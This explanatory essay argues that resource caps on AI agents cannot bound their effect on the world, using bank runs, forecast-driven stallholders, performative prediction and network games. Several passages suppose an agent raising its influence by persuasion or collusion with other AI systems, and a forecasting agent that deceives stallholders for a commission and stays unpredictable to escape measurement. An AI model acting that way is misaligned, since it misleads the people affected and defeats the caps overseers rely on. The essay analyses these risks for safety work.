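# Why an AI agent's effect on its environment depends on the goals of those who react to it

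## What is environmental gain, and why does a resource cap depend on it?

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages, buying things or calling other programs. Its operators often set a resource cap, which is any upper limit on what the agent may use, whether money, computing time, energy or number of actions. They usually do this to control costs. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with an engineering team that ran a research system of four agents. Two of them fell into a loop of asking for clarification, ran unnoticed for eleven days and left a bill of $47,000. Ye and Tan propose a contract that gives the agent a budget for each resource and ends the run when the agent exhausts one of them. Their sample budgets include 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), 50 calls to outside services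 and five dollars of external cost. If the agent delegates work, the budgets it hands on must fit inside its own.

These limits cap what the agent consumes, but safety depends on how much the world changes as a result. A five-dollar budget limits that change only if five dollars cannot buy a very large one. One of the 50 calls might fetch a weather forecast, and another might post a message that a million people read.

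Environmental gain is the quantity that connects consumption to effect. Take some course of events as the baseline, for example the one in which the agent does nothing. Write u for the agent's input, u₀ for its input in the baseline, and y(u) for the state of the environment that follows from u. Then

gain = the largest value of |y(u) − y(u₀)| / |u − u₀|

over every input u, other than u₀ itself, that the agent could choose. Suppose the cap keeps |u − u₀| at or below R, and suppose the gain is at most g. It follows that

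|y(u) − y(u₀)| ≤ g × R.

With a cap of 100 units and a gain of at most 3, the environment can change by at most 300. Without a bound on g, the cap does not limit the change. For example, a gain of 10,000 would allow a change of a million units. Cutting the cap to 50 does not help, because a gain of 20,000 would allow the same change. The inequality is plain arithmetic, and Ye and Tan do not claim it for their contracts, which set R and leave g open.

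### The number depends on the baseline and the measure

The gain of an electrical relay, for example, depends on the baseline from which it is measured. A relay is a switch in which a small current through a coil creates a magnetic field, which closes a contact and lets a much larger current flow in a separate circuit. If the coil needs 0.05 amperes to close the contact, and the other circuit then carries 10 amperes, the gain from a baseline of no current is 10 / 0.05, or 200. If the coil already carries 0.049 amperes at the baseline, another 0.001 amperes closes the contact, and the same relay has a gain of 10 / 0.001, or 10,000.

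Baselines cause more trouble when another agent is ready to act. Arbital's *Low impact*, a reference page on AI systems that avoid large side effects, uses "the AI does nothing" as its baseline. It describes a case, credited to Stuart Armstrong, in which two AI systems share a task and each would take over all of it if the other stopped. Measured individually against that baseline, each has a gain near zero because the other would have done the work anyway, even though together they may change a great deal.

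The choice of measure matters just as much. According to Arbital, a measure that counts everything the agent influences at all would give every action the maximum score, since even a switching transistor has some tiny effect on distant matter. A measure that counts only yearly deaths would give a score of zero to an agent that cured cancer and then killed as many people as it had saved. The input also needs a unit, because a message that costs a hundredth of a cent to send can have an enormous gain per dollar but a modest gain per message. A figure for gain therefore means little without a stated baseline and units for both the input and the effect.

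### Relays and bank customers

Once those choices are settled, the relay's construction determines its gain. An engineer can calculate the gain from the coil and the contact and expect repeated tests to give the same value, regardless of who sends the current or what they want.

In another example, a bank's customers take the place of the relay, and an online rumour that the bank is in trouble takes the place of the coil current. Whether anything happens depends on whether the customers decide to act to protect their own money. They are strategic responders, meaning people, firms or AI systems that choose how to react to the agent's output in pursuit of their own goals.

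Suppose a bank has two customers, Anna and Ben, who have each deposited 100. The bank has lent out most of the money and can raise only 120 today. If both customers leave their money in, the bank will pay each of them 110 next year. If only one withdraws today, that customer gets 100 and the other gets the remaining 20. If both withdraw today, each gets 60. The table shows their payoffs, with Anna's first. A payoff measures how well an outcome serves a person's goals, and here the only goal is money.

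| | Ben waits | Ben withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna waits** | 110, 110 | 20, 100 |
| **Anna withdraws** | 100, 20 | 60, 60 |

A person's best response is the action that best serves their goals, given what the others do. If Ben waits, Anna's best response is to wait, since 110 is more than 100. If Ben withdraws, her best response is to withdraw, since 60 is more than 20. The same holds for Ben. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a combination of actions in which nobody gains by changing only their own action. This table has two equilibria, one where both wait and one where both withdraw.

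The rumour doesn't change any payoff in the table, so it can work only by changing what Anna and Ben expect each other to do. Suppose posting the message uses 1 unit of resources, and we measure its effect as the money withdrawn from the bank today, compared with a baseline in which both would have waited. If each expects the other to ignore the rumour, neither withdraws anything and the ratio of effect to resources is 0. If each expects the other to withdraw, they withdraw 120 in total and the ratio is 120. Both outcomes are consistent with the same payoffs, so knowing exactly what Anna and Ben want isn't enough to predict which will happen.

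If the government guarantees 110 to anyone who waits, Anna gets 110 by waiting, whatever Ben does, and at most 100 by withdrawing. The only equilibrium is then for both to wait, so the rumour has no effect. The message and the bank's cash are the same as before, but the guarantee has changed the customers' incentives and reduced the gain from a possible 120 to zero. If the government later removes the guarantee, the possible gain returns to 120.

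The example supports only a limited conclusion, because the bank cannot pay out more than 120. The effect therefore has a ceiling, whatever the bank's customers want. Worst-case bounds start from ceilings like this one, but they may be far too high to be useful.

### Three claims

The argument is that no fixed number describes an environment's gain once the environment includes strategic responders. It contains three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

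1. Gain varies with the responders' goals. The same input from the same agent has a different effect among people who want different things.
2. Gain changes when the responders' incentives change. A value that someone measured in March may be wrong in June, with the same people present, because a new law, price or competitor has altered what serves them best.
3. An agent can raise the gain on purpose. It might promise payments, persuade people, coordinate those who would otherwise have acted separately, or collude with other AI systems.

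Anna and Ben show that incentives can matter in this way, but not that they usually do, or by how much. Deliberate amplification would be the most damaging of the three for a resource cap. Engineers could try to estimate g if it were unknown but stable, but if the agent can raise g, it partly controls how much the cap restrains it. No single paper seems to make the whole argument. Its parts come from economics, machine learning and AI safety, often from work on other questions.

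### Why a safety proof needs a model of the environment

The concern goes back to attempts to prove AI systems safe through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017; first version July 2016) describes a procedure with three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and the property Φ to prove. The verifier outputs yes or no, and a "no" usually comes with an example of how the property fails. A limit on an agent's effect fits this scheme easily, with the cap as part of S, the gain as part of E, and "the change stays below 300" as Φ. If E has the wrong gain, the actual change can exceed 300 even though the proof is valid.

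This can happen even where nobody has goals. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software library that lets other programs open a stream of data, read from it and close it. The environment model is a small test program that reads once. OSS-Verify, a proof pipeline from Anthropic and Theorem, can prove that this test program doesn't crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. But a legitimate program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream runs 16 bytes past the end of the data. The proof is correct, but it covers only one way of using the library, and programmers will use it in others.

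People are harder to model than programs. In the older successes of verification, such as device drivers, the system had a well-defined interface with its environment, and engineers could over-approximate by letting E do more than the real environment ever would, so that the proof covered every real case. Seshia and colleagues doubt that this works for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. It may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and a model that allows every conceivable behaviour will produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. Models of people learned from data are only as good as the data and the features the designer chose. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) found a general lack of support for uncertainty in models of people, including formal reasoning about what a person believes, on which the case of Anna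 and Ben depends.

Seshia and colleagues suggest that designers identify the assumptions about the environment under which Φ holds, and that the system monitor those assumptions while it runs. This looks feasible for an assumption about the distance between two cars, but it is less clear what sensor would detect that bank customers have begun to expect each other to withdraw their money.

Seshia also co-wrote the best-known recent statement of the programme, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). It combines a world model (its name for E), a safety specification and a verifier, and defines the guarantee as holding relative to the world model. The model is meant to cover every future effect that bears on safety, with over-approximation where feasible. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable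 and highly accurate. They therefore propose a nondeterministic model that lists a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to check the specification against all of them.

For the bank, that means choosing whether to include "withdraw" in the set. If it does, the proof is sound but has to allow for the full 120, which leads to the false alarms that Seshia and his co-authors warned of in 2016. If it leaves "withdraw" out, the bound is much better but depends on an assumption about what the customers want and expect.

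Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. One of their replies is to include the chance of model error in the calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps should hold with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, that lower bound is about 37 per cent after a thousand steps. Estimating ε is the harder problem, as their own example about testing, rather than proof, shows. A million miles of safe driving suggests a failure rate below one per million miles, but the estimate may stop holding if human drivers get used to autonomous cars and drive more aggressively around them. An ε estimated from past behaviour would become outdated in the same way. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) raises a similar problem for robots, since people's counteractions change with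 the robot's path.

A stronger reply is that every strategy for making AI safe relies on some beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, and it means the three claims count only against writing g into the model as a constant. Someone could still build a model in which g depends on the responders' goals, though *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still described world models with formal guarantees as challenging to construct.

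Several of the 2024 authors have since turned to problems where the environment is easier to describe. Dalrymple directed Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In ARIA's 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, he named a formally verified firewall as his leading candidate for a demonstration. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis by his successor and co-author Ammann, makes cybersecurity the initial focus. They cite the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, not the difficulty of modelling people. Ammann still uses a "do-nothing" baseline for measuring harm, and suggests that in scientific modelling, such as in epidemiology and macroeconomics, verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness.

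Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, has studied these reactions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose an AI that only makes predictions, with a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far above those of withholding it. They argue that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. This guarantee depends on the available data, so it may not cover a hazard the data don't reveal. The design also accounts for forecasts that change what they forecast. The predictor treats the release of an answer as an intervention and predicts what follows. If several answers would each come true once released, as might happen with "there will be a run on the bank" and "there will be no run", an outer program picks among them by explicit criteria.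 The guarantee covers a single predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether it holds when several interact.

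## How do other agents' goals set the size of the gain?

Suppose an AI agent publishes a daily sunshine forecast for a seaside town, and the stallholders use it to decide how much stock to order. Write θ for the forecast, in hours of sunshine above the seasonal average, and x for the number of crates that a stallholder usually orders. She can change her order to x′, and she chooses the x′ that makes

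v·θ·x′ − (k/2)(x′ − x)²

as large as possible. Here v is what she gains from following the forecast: for each forecast hour, every crate earns her v euros. The part after the minus sign is the cost of departing from her usual order. A change twice as large costs four times as much, and a higher k makes every change more expensive.

At the best x′, the slope of this expression is zero. That gives vθ − k(x′ − x) = 0, and therefore

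x′ − x = (v/k)·θ.

An average forecast (θ = 0) leaves her order unchanged, so it is a natural baseline. Each forecast hour above or below that baseline moves her order by v/k crates. The gain is the size of v/k, and the sign of v gives the direction. Both v and k describe the stallholder, and the formula has no term for how the agent works or what it spends.

The table shows three stallholders who all have k = 2.

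| Stallholder | v | Change in order per forecast hour |
|---|---|---|
| Newsagent with a drinks fridge | 1 | 0.5 crates more |
| Ice-cream seller | 10 | 5 crates more |
| Umbrella seller | −1 | 0.5 crates fewer |

On a forecast of one extra hour, five crates give the ice-cream seller the largest profit. They bring in 50 euros and cost 25, which leaves her 25. Four or six crates would leave her 24.

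Suppose the agent's operators want no stallholder's order to change by more than ten crates, and they cap the forecast at eight hours above average. At that cap, the newsagent changes her order by 4 crates and the ice-cream seller changes hers by 40, so the cap keeps only the newsagent within the limit. A limit on money or messages would not restrain θ at all, because publishing a forecast of eight hours takes no more of either than publishing a forecast of one.

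The gain also changes when incentives change. If a new wholesaler takes back unsold crates and k falls from 2 to 0.5, the newsagent's gain rises from 0.5 to 2. Her goal is still to make money and the forecast is the same, but changing her order now costs her less.

In a mixed population, where half the stalls have v = 1 and half have v = −1, sending every stall the same forecast changes each stall's order but not the town's total. An agent that can send each stall its own forecast could tell the newsagents to expect sun and the umbrella sellers to expect rain, so that all of them order more. The gain in total orders would then rise from zero to half a crate per stall for each forecast hour, even though no stallholder's goals have changed.

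### The same quantity in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have a general version of v/k. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that alter what they predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges him a higher interest rate, for example, and the higher rate makes default more likely. They describe the reaction by a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of people's data once people have reacted to a predictive model with settings θ. They call the map ε-sensitive if, for every pair of settings θ and θ′,

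W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖.

W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance people's data must be shifted to turn one distribution into the other. The number ε plays the same role as the bound g on environmental gain. If every stallholder has the same v and k, switching from forecast θ′ to θ shifts each of them by (v/k)(θ − θ′), so the smallest valid ε is |v|/k.

Perdomo and colleagues simulate this case in credit scoring. Their loan applicants want a low predicted risk of default and face a quadratic penalty for changing their records, which corresponds to v = −1 and k = 1/ε. The researchers took 18,357 records from a public credit dataset and let the simulated applicants adjust three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. The bank then repeatedly retrained its model on the adjusted data. With a small ε the model settled within a few rounds, and with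 a large ε it never settled. Only the applicants' penalty differed between runs, while the retraining procedure stayed the same. The records were real, but the researchers chose ε and programmed the reactions, so the simulation doesn't measure the ε of real loan applicants.

Both versions leave out reactions to reactions, which can enlarge a shift further. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), feedback of strength one half doubles the shift.

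### Outside options

The stallholders had no alternative forecast to turn to. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, ask how much a firm can change people who do have alternatives. They define its performative power as

P = the largest value, over actions f in F, of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

F is the set of actions the firm can take. For each person u, z(u) is their current data and z_f(u) is what their data would be if the firm took action f. dist measures how far apart the two are, and E takes the expected value when the outcome is random. If F contains forecasts of up to one hour above or below average, and the current forecast is average, then P for the three stallholders is (0.5 + 5 + 0.5)/3 = 2 crates.

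Performative power is closely related to gain, but the change is not divided by the size of the input. If F contains exactly the actions that a resource cap permits, P is the largest average change per person that the agent can cause within its cap, which is what the cap's designers want to know.

Hardt and colleagues go on to bound P in a model where a firm sets a rule and people alter themselves to pass it. Their running example is a video platform whose algorithm decides which channels to promote, while creators adjust the length, type or description of their videos to suit it. Say that promotion is worth 10 to a creator. Her outside option is what she can get without dealing with the platform, perhaps by posting on a rival site. If the outside option is worth 4, she will spend at most 6 on meeting the platform's rule. Hardt and colleagues write Δγ for this surplus, which is the value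 of the service minus the outside option, or zero if the outside option is better. They then prove that

P ≤ 2LΔγ,

where L is the largest change that one unit of cost can buy. The 2 is there because a creator may already have spent her whole surplus moving in one direction to satisfy today's rule. A new rule could draw her equally far in the opposite direction from where she began. With L = 1, the bound depends on the outside option as follows.

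| Value of promotion | Outside option | Surplus Δγ | Bound on P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Like the bank's 120 in cash, this bound is a ceiling, but it depends on the creators' alternatives rather than the platform's budget. If the rival site gets worse and the creators' outside option falls from 9 to 4, the ceiling rises from 2 to 12 without any change to the platform. An agent that wanted more influence could try to make the creators' alternatives worse.

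A firm often can't reach the ceiling, because a single rule for everybody doesn't move creators who already pass it comfortably or are too far from passing to try. Hardt and colleagues show that a firm can move people the most when it sets a separate rule for each person, for much the same reason that separate forecasts gave the agent more control over the town's orders.

The proof also assumes that the creators know the rule and respond to it optimally, and that their cost of changing is a metric, which means among other things that a detour never costs less than the direct route. The stallholders' costs break that condition when k = 2, because adding two crates at once costs 4 euros, while adding them one at a time costs 2 euros in total. Very small changes also cost almost nothing, so L would be infinite and the bound useless. The reasoning behind the bound still works, though. A stallholder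 with a surplus of 9 euros would change her usual order by at most 3 crates, since 3² = 9.

### Competition and collusion

Adding a second firm can remove performative power. In a model by Hardt and colleagues, two lenders each accept applicants above some credit score. Applicants can raise their scores at a cost, and they always go to whichever lender treats them better. Each lender earns a fixed amount on a good borrower and loses the same amount on a bad one, and neither will adopt a rule that loses money overall. Hardt and colleagues prove that in a symmetric equilibrium, where both lenders use the same threshold, each has zero performative power.

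This is because competition has pushed both lenders' thresholds down to the lowest level that doesn't lose money. If one lender raises its threshold, applicants go to the other, whose threshold they already meet, so no applicant has to change anything. If it lowers its threshold, it makes a loss, which the model rules out. Hardt and colleagues compare this to Bertrand competition, where two shops selling identical goods undercut each other until neither makes a profit. The result holds however much the applicants need a loan.

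Two lenders can each have zero power and still have a large effect together. Applicants may be working hard to reach the threshold that both lenders use, and the zero means only that neither lender could change their behaviour by acting alone. Armstrong's two AI systems, each ready to take over the other's share of a task, had a gain near zero for a similar reason. If both lenders raised their thresholds together, the applicants would have no other lender to turn to and would have to respond. An auditor who examined the lenders one at a time would record zero power for each and miss their joint effect.

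In a separate model, Hardt and colleagues consider many firms that share a population equally, with each person picking a firm at random. With ten firms, a change by one of them reaches a tenth of the people, so each firm has a tenth of a monopolist's power. If the monopolist's power is 12, each firm has 1.2, and all ten have 12 if they collude. Collusion here only adds up the power the firms already had, whereas it gives the two lenders power that neither had alone.

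These results depend on how readily people switch. The loan applicants always compare both offers and switch for the slightest advantage, and the two loans are perfect substitutes. If a third of the applicants stayed with their usual lender out of habit, a lender that raised its threshold would still change that third's behavior. The models also assume collusion, so they don't show how often AI agents would manage it.

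### What experiments have measured

An investigator can estimate performative power without modelling the market. P is the largest effect of any action in F, so the measured effect of one action is a lower bound on P. Hardt and colleagues took an estimate from Narayanan and Kalyanam's older study of search advertising. Showing an advertisement in the top slot instead of the second produced 0.0048 more clicks per display, or 21 per cent more than the second slot's average.

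*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports an experiment in which more than 80 people installed a browser extension that rearranged their search results at random. The extension recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42 per cent. Moving it down two places cut them by more than half, and the loss reached 66 per cent where advertisements or shopping boxes also appeared. The European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results.

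*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, uses the 66 per cent to estimate how much of a competing website's search traffic Google controls. Suppose that 80 per cent of the site's search visitors arrive through Google, that the site ranks in the top two places for 70 per cent of those visits, and that the average effect is four fifths of 66 per cent. Google then controls 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30 per cent, of the site's search traffic. Of these inputs, only the 66 per cent was measured.

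These effects look surprisingly large next to the theory of outside options, because somebody who wants the demoted result need only look one line further down, and another search engine is free. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point to the pull of prominent positions, people's limited capacity to process information and their trust in the platform. The experiment does not refute the bound 2LΔγ, because a click is not the kind of costly change that the bound covers. But it suggests that good alternatives are poor evidence of a small gain, because people may not compare them.

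No later figure seems to be called "performative power", but experiments reported in 2025 and 2026 measured comparable effects, some of them from actions that the 2024 experiment could not have included. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a randomised field experiment in which the AI-written summaries that Google places above its results cut clicks on the ordinary results by 38 per cent, with no increase in user satisfaction. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a product from a selection in which one item in five was sponsored, so random choice would pick a sponsored item about 20 per cent of the time. When a chat agent only listed the sponsored items first, 26.8 per cent of people chose one, which was not significantly more than with an ordinary search page. When the agent argued for the sponsored items, 55.5 per cent chose one, even with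 a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand.

An auditor who had tested only the order of the list would have estimated the agent's effect at about 7 percentage points above chance, but the agent could produce more than 35. Testing a finite list of actions gives only a lower bound on the effect. That is useful to a competition authority that wants to prove a firm has power, but a safety case for a resource cap needs an upper bound.

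Small effects are also hard to detect. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) shows that the number of interventions an investigator needs to tell whether predictions influence outcomes becomes prohibitive as the effect shrinks. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a rise from 50 to 51 per cent with two groups takes about 40,000 people per group, and a rise from 50 to 50.1 per cent takes about four million per group. Across a hundred million users, the smaller effect would still change what 100,000 people do.

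### Is the gain fixed once everyone's strategy is fixed?

A critic could accept all of these numbers and still argue that the environment has a fixed gain. In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan that specifies what a responder will do after every possible message, price change or new law. If everyone except the agent has a fixed plan, each input leads to one outcome, or to one set of probabilities over outcomes. An engineer can then treat the ice-cream seller much like the relay, as a component that turns a forecast hour into five crates. Her plan already covers what she would do if the government taxed ice cream, so the component includes her response to changed incentives.

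Perdomo and colleagues take people's response to a model as given, requiring that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data. Both sides of an older debate about economic forecasts, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, also took people's response as given. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that published forecasts defeat themselves, since people act on them and thereby change the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in 1954, as did Herbert Simon, that some forecast will come true after publication as long as the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, plotting one against the other gives an unbroken line from the left edge of a square to the right edge. That line has to meet the diagonal somewhere, and there the forecast equals the outcome.

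The critic's claim is mathematically correct, but it doesn't tell us which plans to hold fixed. In the case of Anna and Ben, the same payoffs were consistent with two pairs of plans that had very different gains.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised a deeper problem with the statistical models that governments used to predict the effects of new policies. Economists had estimated these models from past data on how households and firms behaved. Lucas argued that behaviour depends on the policy people expect, so a new policy changes the relationships that the economists had estimated. For example, households tend to save most of a tax cut they believe is temporary and spend much more of one they believe is permanent. A government that has only ever made temporary cuts will have data showing little extra spending, and it will badly underestimate the effect of a permanent cut.

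Suppose an AI agent makes the stallholders' forecasts. The ice-cream seller's v is 10 because the forecasts are usually right, and engineers who watch her for a summer measure a gain of 5. The agent then starts earning a commission from the ice-cream wholesaler and forecasts sunshine that never arrives. After a few weeks of melted stock, she reckons that a forecast hour is worth only 1 euro a crate to her, and the gain falls to 0.5.

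The opposite order is worse for safety. Suppose engineers test a new agent before anyone trusts it, measure a gain of 0.5 and choose a cap to match. As the agent builds up a record of accurate forecasts, the gain rises to 5. The agent can now cause ten times the change the engineers planned for without exceeding the cap.

The critic can reply that the plan should include trust, for instance as a rule to follow the forecast once it has been right 30 days in a row. The plan is then fixed again, but the gain now depends on the agent's record, which the agent chooses. The agent therefore controls part of g, contrary to the critic's original claim.

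A field experiment on the social network X offers some evidence that the past matters in this way. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged and moved towards more conservative opinions. The change persisted after the algorithm was switched off again, according to *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026). If so, users with the same chronological feed can hold different opinions depending on what they saw earlier, and their current feed alone cannot account for their current opinions. This might also help explain why earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found no political effect, since they only switched the algorithm off and would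 miss an effect that persists afterwards.

Responders may also react to who the agent is. Suppose an ice-cream seller knows that one agent belongs to the national weather service and another to her wholesaler. Both publish the same forecast at the same cost, but she orders five extra crates in response to the first and half a crate in response to the second. Identical inputs have led to outcomes that differ by 4.5 crates, so no finite g can satisfy the inequality that a cap relies on. The critic could count the agent's identity as part of its input, but someone would then have to define how far apart two identities are, and a limit on spending would still not constrain the difference.

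The responder's beliefs about the agent's policy can reverse her response. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (2026) analyses a shopping platform that chooses which product to display most prominently, and a consumer who understands how it chooses. In the model's equilibrium, seeing a product in the prominent position may make her think better of it and stop searching, or think worse of it and search more. Which happens depends on how likely she already thought it was that the platform's more profitable product would suit her.

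The same point limits what we can conclude from the search experiment. The browser extension chose an arrangement at random for each search, so participants had little chance to learn a new ranking rule. The 42 per cent figure measures how people responded while they still expected the top result to be the best. If Google demoted the best results permanently, its users might learn to look further down.

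### Where the objection holds

The critic's view is more plausible over short periods. On the first day of false forecasts, the ice-cream seller still orders five extra crates an hour because she has no reason to change her plan yet. For a single unexpected action, a gain that engineers measured last month may be a good guide. Some responders are programs with fixed rules, such as spam filters, and these are like relays until somebody edits them. The critic can also point out that the largest gain over every possible plan is a fixed number, even if it is too large to be useful.

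Lucas's argument also suggests a way to predict people's behaviour, by modelling what they want and what their options cost, then working out what they would do under each policy. For the stallholder, engineers would estimate k and what a truly sunny hour is worth to her, then use these to derive the gain from how reliable she expects the forecasts to be. They would then have a g for each policy the agent might follow, which is much better than a single g measured under one policy.

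Such models often describe people badly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review the problems with assuming a perfectly rational, typical person. The assumption produces sudden jumps in behaviour that data often don't show, and stable outcomes can disappear from the model as soon as some fraction of people stop acting strategically. Adding random noise to people's responses makes the conclusions more robust, but researchers still don't know how best to connect individual behaviour to the behaviour of a population. The approach has a further weakness when the responders are AI systems because, while human tastes change slowly, a developer can give an AI system new goals overnight by retraining it or rewriting its instructions.

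### When anticipation removes the effect

Responders who foresee what an agent will do can also cancel its effect. The best-known case comes from monetary policy. In 1975 Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace analysed an economy in which output departs from its normal level only when prices differ from what people expected. In simplified form,

y = a × (m − mᵉ),

where y is the departure of output from normal, m is the money supply, mᵉ is the money supply that people expected and a is a positive number. Suppose the central bank follows a known rule, such as adding 3 units of money whenever the economy is weak. People see that the economy is weak, expect the 3 units and adjust their wages and prices in advance. Then m equals mᵉ and output does not respond at all. If a is 2 and the bank adds 5 units when people expected 3, output rises by 4. The response comes entirely from the 2 units that surprised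 them.

The stallholders can do the same thing to a dishonest forecaster. If they know that the agent always adds three hours to please the wholesaler, they subtract three hours and order what they would have ordered anyway, so the exaggeration has a gain of zero. But if the agent adds four hours one morning, the ice-cream seller subtracts three, believes the remaining hour and orders five crates too many. An agent that wants to have an effect therefore has a reason to be unpredictable. If engineers measured a gain of zero while the agent was behaving predictably, that result would offer little protection.

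The cancellation also depends on the strong assumptions that people know the rule, have the same information as the central bank and are free to adjust. Stanley Fischer showed in 1977 that if workers have signed wage contracts lasting several years, even a fully predictable policy affects output, because the central bank can respond to events that happened after they signed. A stallholder who had to order her ice cream in April would be in the same position. Knowing the rule can also be difficult. *Platform-Induced Coordination* treats it as natural that users of a large platform have only a rough idea of what it is doing, since they cannot observe the algorithm that selects their feed.

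In practice the damping is often partial. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that if a navigation service reports a clear road, drivers switch to it and the road fills up, so it ends up less clear than reported. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment that switched off personalised recommendations for some users of TipTop, a social media platform. These users saw less toxic content, and they viewed 35 fewer posts in a month than other users, who viewed roughly 250. Their sharing of toxic posts did not change in proportion to their exposure (p = 0.002), as it would have if people simply passed on a fixed share of what they saw. A survey found no difference in political attitudes between the groups.

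## When do agents who react to one another multiply a small push?

So far each stallholder has reacted only to the forecast, but on a real promenade they would also react to one another. A well-stocked ice-cream stall draws visitors, some of whom also buy a newspaper, so when one stallholder orders more, the others profit from ordering more too. Economists call such orders strategic complements. If the stalls compete for a fixed number of visitors, each extra crate at one stall takes sales from the others. Orders are then strategic substitutes, meaning that each stallholder wants to order less when the others order more.

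The usual model of these reactions is a linear network game. Number the stallholders from 1 to n. Write aᵢ for the change in stallholder i's order from her usual one, and bᵢ for the change she would make if nobody else changed theirs. The forecast sets bᵢ, which is the direct push she receives. Her best response is

aᵢ = bᵢ + s × (gᵢ₁a₁ + gᵢ₂a₂ + … + gᵢₙaₙ).

The number gᵢⱼ measures how strongly stallholder j's order affects stallholder i. The number s gives the overall strength of these reactions, and is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2019), in *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, derive the rule from a payoff much like the stallholder's earlier one, except that her gain from each crate also depends on the others' orders.

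In equilibrium all n equations hold at once. Put the changes in a column a, the pushes in a column b and the links in an n-by-n grid G. Then a = b + sGa, and solving for a gives

a = (I − sG)⁻¹b.

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any column unchanged when it multiplies it, and the exponent −1 denotes the matrix inverse, which does the work of division. The inverse can also be written as a sum:

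(I − sG)⁻¹ = I + sG + s²G² + s³G³ + …

The first term is the push. The second is the stallholders' reaction to one another's first change, the third is their reaction to that reaction, and so on. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) describes these terms as effects rippling through the network, with longer chains of influence mattering more as s grows.

The sum is finite only if the ripples die out. Multiplying by G scales certain patterns of change without changing their shape, and the scaling factor is called an eigenvalue. If the largest eigenvalue is λ, each ripple in that pattern is sλ times the size of the one before, so the ripples die out if sλ is below 1. When s is negative, the absolute value of sλ must be below 1.

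### Ten stallholders

Suppose there are ten stallholders and each affects every other equally, so that gᵢⱼ is 1 for every pair. The forecast pushes each of them up by one crate. They all end up with the same change a, and each reacts to nine others, so a = 1 + 9sa. It follows that

a = 1 / (1 − 9s).

The 9 is the largest eigenvalue of this network.

| s | 9s | Change in each order after a push of one crate |
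|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −0.90 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.11 | 0.99 | 100 |

At s = 0.10, a stallholder adds 0.10 of a crate for every crate that a neighbour adds, and at s = 0.11 she adds 0.11. Someone watching a single stall would probably not notice the difference, but the whole town reacts ten times as strongly to the same forecast. A new footpath that sends each stall's visitors past a few more of the others might be enough to cause this change. Because the gain is so sensitive to s, engineers would also have to measure s very precisely. If they estimate it at 0.10 but could be off by 0.01 in either direction, the gain is somewhere between 5.3 and 100.

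A short test would not show how different the two towns' final values are. Suppose the stallholders revise their orders once a week in response to the previous week's orders. By the tenth week, the push of one crate has grown to 6.5 crates at s = 0.10 and to 9.6 crates at s = 0.11. The two towns still look fairly similar, although the first is more than halfway to its final value of 10 and the second is less than a tenth of the way to 100. The second town takes 69 weeks to get halfway.

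At s = 0.12 each ripple is 8 per cent larger than the last. The formula then gives −12.5, which would mean that a sunny forecast made everyone order less. It no longer describes where the stallholders end up, because their orders would keep rising until something outside the model, such as a lack of storage space, stopped them. *Equilibria and Systemic Risk in Saturated Networks* (2019) analyses games with limits of this kind. There is exactly one equilibrium if the ripples shrink, but there may be several if they don't. For example, if s = 1/9 and there is no push, all the stallholders can change their orders by the same amount, a, and any value of a satisfies a = 9 × (1/9) × a. The town could therefore settle anywhere between empty shelves and full ones.

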